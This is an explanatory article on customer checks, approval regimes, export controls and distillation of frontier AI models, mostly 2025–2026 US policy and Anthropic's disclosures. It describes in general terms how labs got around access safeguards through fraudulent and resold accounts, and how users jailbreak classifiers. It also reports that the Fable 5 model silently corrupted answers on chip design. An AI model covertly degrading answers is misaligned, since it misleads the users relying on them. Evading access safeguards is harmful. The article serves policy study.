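# Know-your-customer checks and approval regimes for frontier AI models, and the open-weight models that follow them

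## What customer checks and approval mean for an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer usually sells it as an online service, where customers open an account, send requests and pay for what they use. Since 2025, and especially in 2026, developers have kept some of these models from ordinary customers. A company or researcher must show who they are, who owns them or what they want the model for to get access. Developers introduced some of these checks on their own initiative and others because the US government requested or ordered them.

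Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking, are used to find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, both before and during service. Under an approval regime, customers may use a model only after a developer or a government has accepted them. The two don't always go together. A company can check everyone's passport and turn almost nobody away, and a developer can run a very strict approval regime with hardly any paperwork by inviting only a dozen firms it already knows.

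### One skill, two uses

Most of the restrictions concern computer security because abilities in this field are dual use, meaning that the same ability serves both protection and harm. Suppose a program copies text from the network into a space in memory that holds 256 characters, without checking the text's length. Anyone who reads code well will notice that a longer message spills into the neighbouring memory. The program's maintainer would add a line that rejects long messages. An intruder would write a long message whose overflowing part makes the computer run the intruder's commands. Both need the same skill to find the flaw, so a model that can find it for one can find it for the other.

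Security researchers often write a working attack on a flaw, called a proof-of-concept exploit, to show which of many reported flaws needs fixing first. A criminal can put the same exploit into malware. A developer that trains its model to refuse all exploit-writing therefore takes a tool away from defenders too. Since a researcher's request can look identical to a criminal's, it makes sense to ask who is sending it.

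### Why it matters who holds the weights

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the code that runs them. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own computers or a cloud partner's, and customers can use the model only through a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* why this difference matters so much. Weights are information, which people can copy and pass on, but they are also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. As long as the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can require a login, limit the number of requests, monitor what users do, block those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane calls these use controls.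 Developers also need controls on modification and reproduction, to stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy of the model without them.

Publishing the weights gives up both layers. A user can retrain the downloaded model until it no longer refuses anything, on a private machine where nobody keeps a log, and the developer can't recall the file. Partial restrictions have not worked well. Researchers at Microsoft worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. Shevlane also lists stronger protections for models that run on the user's own hardware, such as encrypted weights and networks that fail when someone alters them, but he regards local control as difficult.

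Customer checks do very little if the model's weights can be stolen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the safety policies of twelve AI companies, distinguishes containment (security against theft of the weights) from deployment measures such as filters and usage monitoring. Customer checks are a deployment measure. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A customer can also train a new model on the old one's answers without obtaining the weights. This is called distillation, and a customer who has passed every check can still do it.

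### What banks check

US banks already have to follow know-your-customer rules, which are set out in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights financial crime. Banks, brokers and mutual funds must identify their customers and verify their identities. When a company opens an account, they must do the same for its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. They must also understand the purpose of the relationship well enough to draw up a risk profile, then monitor the account so that they can report suspicious transactions and update customer information.

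Establishing who owns a company is the complicated part. The US rule covers every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus an individual who controls it. If five partners own 20 percent each, none of them meets the ownership threshold, and the bank only has to identify an individual who controls the company. The definition in the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) guidelines sets no percentage. It covers whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer, including people who exercise effective control over a company.

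Monitoring a customer's transactions depends on what the institution has already learned about the customer. *Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force's copy of the international standard, requires institutions to compare transactions with what they know of the customer's business and risk profile. For example, large transfers from a shipping company look odd only if the bank knows the account holder is a dentist.

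An AI developer can borrow all of this, though it fits less well. A bank sees amounts, dates and counterparties, and can compare them with the customer's declared line of business. A developer sees text and code, which may be identical for legitimate security work and for crime. Checks are also burdensome, even for banks. In 2026 FinCEN granted relief from the requirement to identify and verify a customer's beneficial owners again each time the customer opens an account.

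### Identity, purpose and conduct

The word "vetted" can cover three separate acts, and a customer may pass one and fail another. One example is a firm that sells penetration tests, which are attacks on a client's network at the client's request.

Verifying identity establishes that the firm exists, who owns it, and that the person using the model works there, but not what the firm will do later. Approving a purpose means that the firm describes a job, such as testing a hospital's network under contract, and the developer accepts it. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-3, the language model it launched as a service in 2020. According to Shevlane, customers could use it to extract keywords from a text but not for spam, and social media posts needed a case-by-case decision. The firm may not keep to the purpose it declared, so the developer has to monitor use to find out, for example, whether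 the machines under attack belong to the hospital.

Only monitoring has much chance of catching a thief with the firm's password or an employee who has turned malicious. It is also the measure a security firm has most reason to resist, because the logs may describe its clients' weak points.

### Where a check can sit

A check can happen at four points between the hardware and the model's answer. The point furthest from the answer is the rental of computing power, where a cloud company asks who is hiring the chips. This is the only point where a check can also cover someone running an open-weight model, provided they rent their machines.

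The next point of control is the account. The developer, or the cloud company reselling the model, checks the customer at sign-up and can close the account later. On its own, this control can only give a customer the whole model or none of it.

More specific checks apply to particular abilities. In one of Shevlane's examples, Google's image-recognition service could recognise only the faces of a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use that feature. For a model with cyber skills, a provider might separately control access to a command line, connections to security tools, or permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on the customer's own data).

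The last place is the single request, where developers use a safeguard classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks forbidden ones. The classifier doesn't change the model, so developers can serve the same model to the public with the classifier on and to approved customers with it relaxed. Users can sometimes get past a classifier with a jailbreak, a request worded to avoid being blocked. The classifier can also wrongly block the maintainer from the example above, whose question about the overflowing message reads much like the intruder's.

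### From staged release to structured access

In 2019, OpenAI made an early and much-debated attempt to hold back a language model, GPT-2, which came in four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published the smallest (124 million parameters) in February, the next two in May and August, and the largest (1.5 billion) in November. OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and it wanted time to study each size before publishing the next. This approach, in which everyone eventually gets the model but not immediately, is called staged release.

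OpenAI ran a very small approval regime when it gave four research groups early access to the larger models for their own studies. The terms of its standard agreement would look familiar today. A partner could use the model only for listed purposes and could not pass it on. It also had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher.

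Meanwhile, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. One of them decided against publishing. Another group published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done, three months before OpenAI released its own largest version. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that motivated actors could reproduce what OpenAI withheld, and they expected the delay to affect mainly people of low or moderate skill.

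There is only weak evidence that the nine-month delay achieved anything. OpenAI monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but no serious attempt at it. However, the smaller models were free to download all that time, and nobody seems to have done much harm with those either. OpenAI also conceded that it could not see what states or sophisticated criminal groups were doing.

Shevlane uses "structured access" to mean controlled use of a model at arm's length. GPT-3 is his early example, because customers applied for access to a model that never left OpenAI's control. He classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure instead. Holding back its large versions was a crude control, since a smaller model is worse at everything, not only at writing fake news, and nothing stopped users from modifying the versions they had.

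He considers the objection that structured access gives a lot of power to a few companies, which also have a commercial interest in it. He replies that governments or independent bodies can set the rules of access, and that publishing a model leaves each user free to use it but gives them no say over how others do. The second point is correct but limited. The first mostly moves the problem elsewhere, since a government that decides who may use a model can also decide badly or in its own interest.

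### Access that favours defenders

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applied this line of thought to cyber capability. It proposes that developers, who had mostly asked what an attacker might do with a model, also consider which defenders can safely use it, and shape access so that defenders gain more than attackers do. The paper calls this differential access and sets out three options.

| Option | When it fits | Who gets the ability | Main drawback |
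|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest capability, or open models that are already as good | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium to high risk | Verified defenders in tiers; the public gets a version with safeguards | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by default | Small groups could gain the power of a state's hackers, or ordinary defences could fail | A few defenders under strict vetting | Most defenders go without |

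The choice depends on three things, including the model's capability and the developer's goal. The paper rates capability on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's rating is its highest score in any area of cyber work, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is rated 5. The developer's goal matters because a plan to clean up widely used free software calls for different customers than a plan to protect power stations.

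The third is the defender, whom the developer judges by maturity (whether it can keep the access secure and use it well) and criticality (how much depends on it). A maker of operating systems scores high on both and would be among the first to get access. Energy utilities are harder to place because a great deal depends on them, but many lack the staff to use such a model or guard it. The paper often recommends equipping the security companies that serve them instead. It argues that some defenders should benefit even under deny by default. If no outside organization can safely hold the access, the developer or a government could run the model and sell simulated attacks as a service.

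The scheme is a guide to judgement and sets no firm boundaries between its options. Its scale measures what a model can do, which the paper uses as a proxy for risk. According to the paper, detailed work on the actual threats is still missing, and competing developers have a reason to monitor less than their rivals because customers value privacy.

The paper's most important condition is how close open models are to the closed one, which a developer cannot control because it has no say over what its competitors release. Where open models already match the closed one, the paper leans towards promoting access, because a restriction would mostly burden defenders. Where they are just behind, it concedes that restrictions cannot fully keep similar abilities from adversaries. It suggests, for instance, that major software makers might get 90 days with a new model to find the flaws in their own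 products before others can use it. That head start lasts only until someone publishes weights that are nearly as good, which has lately taken a matter of months. Solaiman and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2019, when OpenAI did not know how soon other laboratories would build and publish something like GPT-2.

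## Customer checks on rented computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most developers rent them from a cloud company because building and running a data centre is too expensive. The cloud company therefore deals with the developer before there is any model to restrict. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) sets out in detail how the US government could use this early contact by having cloud companies check their customers. Microsoft had already called for such checks but said little about how they would work.

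Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting them.

A bill then before Congress would have banned renting computing power to China. Egan and Heim thought this was a mistake. The US can't take back an exported chip or control its use, and a buyer can combine it with others, whereas a cloud company can cut off a rental at any moment and already tracks each customer's use for billing. A ban would also cost US companies business and push China to build up its own supply. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies first identify their largest customers. The government would then require a licence only for those on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list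 of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions.

### A threshold, a file and a report

The scheme would apply only to customers whose chips perform more than a set total number of arithmetic operations. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can work out this number from the bill without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so very few customers would have reached the threshold.

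A cloud company would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off any customer who reached it without completing the check. Egan and Heim didn't expect many borderline cases, because frontier developers use far more computing power than almost anyone else and usually have to negotiate for thousands of chips in advance.

The check resembles a bank's. The company would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and the nationality, home address and official identity number of every beneficial owner. It would compare these with government registries, ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it, and then watch for changes. It would report customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The profile might include close ties to a country of concern, money of unclear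 origin, or a request for much more computing than the best current models had needed. Reports of such requests would give the government early notice of a jump in AI capability, even when the customer was a reputable American firm.

The customer's stated purpose is the hardest thing to verify. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see what a customer is running. Training a new model and running an existing one for many users both take a lot of chips, so a customer could claim to be doing one while doing the other. Egan and Heim hoped that the way a customer connects its chips would help distinguish the two, but left this to further research.

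US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers began to split their deposits into smaller amounts to avoid the reports. An AI developer could likewise spread its work over several cloud companies, or rent through shell companies. Cloud companies could catch some of this by comparing their customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Customer checks also depend on enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

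Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to review it regularly. They accepted that the scheme would miss some models that were already dangerous in 2023, such as specialised ones for chemistry, because a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm the government with reports about harmless customers.

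### From the 2024 proposal to the AI Diffusion Rule

The government already had some authority to act. In 2021, to combat cyber attacks, President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of people opening accounts. Egan and Heim suggested combining this with their own scheme, so that every account would get a light check and the largest customers would get a thorough one.

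The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to collect details such as addresses, means of payment and the internet addresses from which customers logged in. The companies would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers of their services ran the same checks, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyber attacks. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without making the rule final. Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty, but his own 2021 order remained.

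In its last week, the Biden administration published a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers, required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide, and put model weights under export control for the first time. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), a developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Officials would normally have refused a licence, except for 18 friendly countries. The control did not cover open-weight models, which anyone could already download.

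Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left the older chip controls in place. It also warned, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* describes, that supplying a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag, because the models might have military-intelligence uses. The warning did not ban such supply. BIS did not formally remove the rule, including its control on model weights, until November 2026.

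### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Meanwhile, companies had begun to profit from the gap that Egan and Heim had described. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips. Some chips probably went on to China as well, but a company had little reason to smuggle them if it could apparently rent the same computing power legally.

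On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule against this practice, which is a rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

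BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

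"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or five racks of its newer GB200 system, would exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule had let a customer receive more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

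This limits speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold limited the total number of operations. In practice, a speed limit also restricts the size of a job, because a slow enough machine can't finish a large one in a useful time. At 8-bit precision, 12 million TPP is about 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take a little over two years. A real run would take longer, because training never reaches a chip's peak speed.

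Suppose a supplier wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan, which plans to rent 800 of them to a Singaporean firm with a parent company in Shenzhen. The rented chips exceed the limit, so the supplier needs a licence. It must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

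If the data centre starts with only Japanese customers and takes on the Singaporean firm a year later, the duty then falls on the data centre, even though the chips haven't moved. Suppliers must warn their buyers about this at the time of sale, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". US companies get no exemption for the data centres they run abroad.

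The checks have to go beyond the data centre's immediate customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or to provide models to one. A French start-up that rents computing in Norway and sells access to its model in Shanghai might count. A chip supplier would then depend on the start-up's knowledge of its own customers, three steps away from the sale. A supplier seems unlikely to be able to check this reliably, and the rule's presumption against anyone who can't get answers will probably make some data centres turn such customers away.

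One exemption applies to computing that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The exemption requires a report to BIS and doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with a US headquarters or US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties, though the rule's summary names only the other five countries.

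The rule covers chips that have left the United States, so it does not apply when a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in the United States, as the National Law Review notes. The 2024 proposal would have covered those rentals.

### Is renting a computer an export?

US export law controls goods, software and technology. When a customer rents time on a computer, the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the user no controlled goods, software or technology. Further opinions in 2011 and 2014 built on this reading, and the cloud industry came to rely on it.

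The new rule tries to avoid the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental. When a supplier exports a chip, the government may ask what the buyer will do with it. This seems sound for new shipments, since US export law has long restricted goods according to their intended use. The argument is weaker for chips that a data centre already owns. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer" of the chips within the foreign country, even if the chips have not moved. In practice, the owner then needs a licence to rent out its own computer, which is very close to regulating the service that BIS had said was beyond its powers. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which legal prohibition the 90-day licences for existing data centres would lift.

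Critics can also point to BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of US technology through cloud services. The bill has some support in both parties but had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If BIS already had this power, it is fair to ask why it wanted Congress to grant it. The argument isn't decisive, because an agency may want a clear statute to avoid lawsuits over a power it thinks it already has. Still, a company challenging the rule would surely raise it.

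The dispute also covers past arrangements. An October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this always covered data centres abroad where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power, and it tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about such past arrangements contestable. The May 2025 warning also casts doubt on those claims, because it treated training models for Chinese companies as a sign of possible military use and did not mention a general ban on renting these companies most of a data centre. The warning can be reconciled with BIS's current position, but a company that read both the rule and the warning at the time could reasonably have thought that the rentals were legal.

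The outcome matters for AI models as well as chips, because the Commerce Department had already treated access to a model as an export in a June 2026 letter.

### What a check on computing can and cannot stop

Checks on rented computing are best suited to slowing a rival's largest training runs. These runs need many chips in one place with fast connections between them, which is hard to hide from the company that owns the chips. If a Chinese developer loses access to such a cluster in Malaysia, it has to wait for a licence, use Chinese chips, smuggle in American ones or rent elsewhere. All of these take time or money. Nobody yet knows how much time, as the rule took effect only in November 2026 and existing data centres have until February to obtain licences.

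The rule may have only a modest effect. It does not cover data centres in the United States. Its limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one system, so a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Splitting the chips up this way would be awkward for one huge training run, but fine for many smaller experiments or for further training of an existing open-weight model. The US government also licenses some direct chip sales to China, under conditions set by a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States. The January rule also relies on the Chinese recipient to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, by requiring it to run its own customer checks.

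None of this affects a model that someone has already trained and published. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, and many large open-weight models fit on one server with eight chips. The November rule lets a data centre rent 94 eight-chip H100 servers to Chinese companies before it needs a licence. A criminal group that downloads a model to look for software flaws would stay far below that threshold. Egan and Heim deliberately excluded the running of models from their proposal.

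A light identity check on every cloud account, as in the 2021 order, could at least let investigators identify who had rented a server. The cloud company could not learn from the check which model the server was running, and a group with its own server would not need an account.

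## Refusing customers by country and ownership, and the copying of models through their outputs

A Chinese developer that can't rent enough chips can still pay for an American model's answers and train its own model on them. Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, does not sell it in China, but Chinese companies kept using it, partly through subsidiaries registered in other countries.

### The ownership rule of September 2025

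Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, closed this gap in the company's terms of service. Anthropic now refuses any organisation controlled through its ownership from a place where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The Decoder reported that the rule took effect at once and also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and called it the first such step by a major US AI company.

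Suppose a software firm has its registration, staff and bank account in Singapore, and a company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of it through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. A block by location would let the firm in, but the ownership rule excludes it. Large Chinese groups have many subsidiaries of this kind, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that the rule could affect.

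If the Shenzhen company owned 60 percent of the holding company, which owned 60 percent of the Singapore firm, its share of the Singapore firm would be only 36 percent, although it would control both. The broader wording about control probably covers this case. It is less clear whether that wording covers a Singapore firm that a Chinese citizen owns personally, because the 50 percent test counts only what companies own.

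Anthropic gave several reasons for the rule. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, and moving an office abroad doesn't free it from that pressure. Products built with Claude could be used by a hostile military. Chinese companies could also use Claude to improve their own models, through distillation for example, and then compete with American ones. This last reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic would face some of that competition.

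The rule is a term in a private contract, and Anthropic's main penalty is closing the account. Anthropic announced whom it would refuse, but not how it would find out who owns a customer.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each word the teacher wrote. The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student or grade its attempts. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

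Distillers most want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If the teacher model fixes a crashing program by changing one line, its answer gives the student model only the corrected line. The reasoning also shows which files the teacher read, which explanations it ruled out and how it tested the repair, and the student can apply these methods to other programs.

### What Anthropic found

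In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might look like the activity of an ordinary busy customer. Their combined activity made them detectable, because hundreds of accounts would send variations of the same request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated their timing.

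Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic used the metadata to trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

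A second disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and named seven Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
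| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran a resale service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times its entire total in the February disclosure, though some of that growth may come from better detection. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had given US lawmakers a much lower figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Both Alibaba figures can be right if its traffic averaged over 2 million exchanges a day after 5 June, which is plausible because Anthropic measured a peak of nearly 3 million. But Anthropic may also have found older traffic that it had missed.

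The counts don't measure training data directly. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved at least part of the resulting exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

### False identities, intermediaries and resold accounts

The laboratories mostly reached Claude through resellers, which opened accounts under false identities or used credentials stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, so closing a single account achieved little.

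The ownership rule is easy to evade if Anthropic can't identify the owner. Anthropic says MiniMax's shell company had no obvious link to MiniMax and sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* describes resellers setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. A shell company in the United States would pass any check that looked only at the country of registration. The article relies on other outlets' reporting, including an estimate of tens of thousands of resellers across China, so its numbers should be treated with some caution.

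Even when a provider correctly identifies an account holder, it may not know who is making the request. Anthropic describes a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of one person. Moonshot passed the request to Claude through an account that seemed to belong to someone else. The user thought they were using a Chinese model.

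A laboratory can also get transcripts without having an account. SenseTime bought conversations that other companies had recorded while real users talked to Claude through those companies' apps or routing services. Anthropic can close a customer's account, but it can't take back text the customer has already received, just as a developer can't recall published weights.

### The dispute over the accusations

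Almost all the evidence about these campaigns comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. Outsiders can't easily check its attributions, because they depend on records that only Anthropic and a few partners hold. But according to Just Security, OpenAI also told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, and Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models. These accounts make it more likely that the practice is real and widespread, though they don't confirm any particular count.

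The accused companies have said little in reply. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation from OpenAI during peer review of its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It denied that R1 had learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but conceded that its web training data probably contained some AI-written text.

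Fortune (2026) asks where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. That weakens Anthropic's moral complaint about copying, but it does not excuse the use of stolen credentials, which would be wrong whatever the buyer's purpose.

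The US government has sided with the developers. In April 2026 the White House committed to combating the distillation of American models. Lawfare reports that Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign "brazen" because it took place only weeks later.

### Anthropic's defences

Before the February disclosure, Anthropic had tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types fraudsters had exploited most. It can also require account holders to verify their identity if an account shows signs of resale or use from an excluded country, and it bans accounts that fail. The later defences focus on the models' outputs.

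In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It sells the same model with fewer safeguards to vetted customers as Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable redirects certain requests, including suspected distillation, to a weaker model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work.

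He was at least partly right. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills and gave up. But Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to another American developer's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Zhipu took the cyber solutions mainly from the other developer's model and used Opus mostly to grade them. One developer's safeguards therefore protect much less if a competitor sells similar answers with weaker safeguards.

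Anthropic also protects Claude's reasoning by giving it to developers who build on Claude only in encrypted form. Their programs send it back with the next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check, introduced with Fable 5.1, that the earlier conversation hasn't changed when the reasoning is sent back. If it has changed, the request fails unless the developer agrees to continue without the reasoning. At first the check applied only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic extended it to every account that uses those models through its programming interface. On the new models, only the account that received a piece of reasoning, or one linked to it, can send it back for Claude to use, so a laboratory can't easily move the reasoning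 it has collected to a new account after a ban.

These measures burden honest customers. Many programs shorten or rewrite long conversations for good reasons, and their developers have to adapt the programs or pay for more output. Fable 5 also had hidden limits on help with developing frontier models. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the model would silently corrupt its answers on subjects such as chip design for machine learning. Willison (2026) later noted that Anthropic had withdrawn the policy after researchers protested.

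Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates from early evidence that harvested data fell by "around 90 to 99%". The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier that wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in under two hours, and has charged for certain blocked requests since 24 September. Anthropic also says it has given up significant revenue, which suggests that distillers had been large paying customers.

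The reduction would still leave many exchanges because the original amounts were enormous. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90 percent, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as all three laboratories in the February disclosure had collected together. A fall of 99 percent would leave 1.5 million. In Anthropic's own experiments, fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected produced large gains. Anthropic's estimate of the reduction also can't include extraction that it fails to detect. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic admits that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, and expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other.

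### How much distillation shortens the lag

Lax customer checks allow distillation, which can shorten the open-weight lag (the time before an open-weight model matches a closed one) that stricter checks are supposed to protect. Several of the accused laboratories publish their models' weights. If one of them buys Claude's answers in June and trains on them over the summer, then by autumn anyone, including people Anthropic would never accept as customers, may be able to download a model containing some of what the laboratory's model learned from Claude.

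Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the clearest example so far. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted cyber skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, and a US government testing centre later rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work released up to then. The rating is consistent with Anthropic's claim, but it doesn't show how good GLM-5.3 would have been without the extraction.

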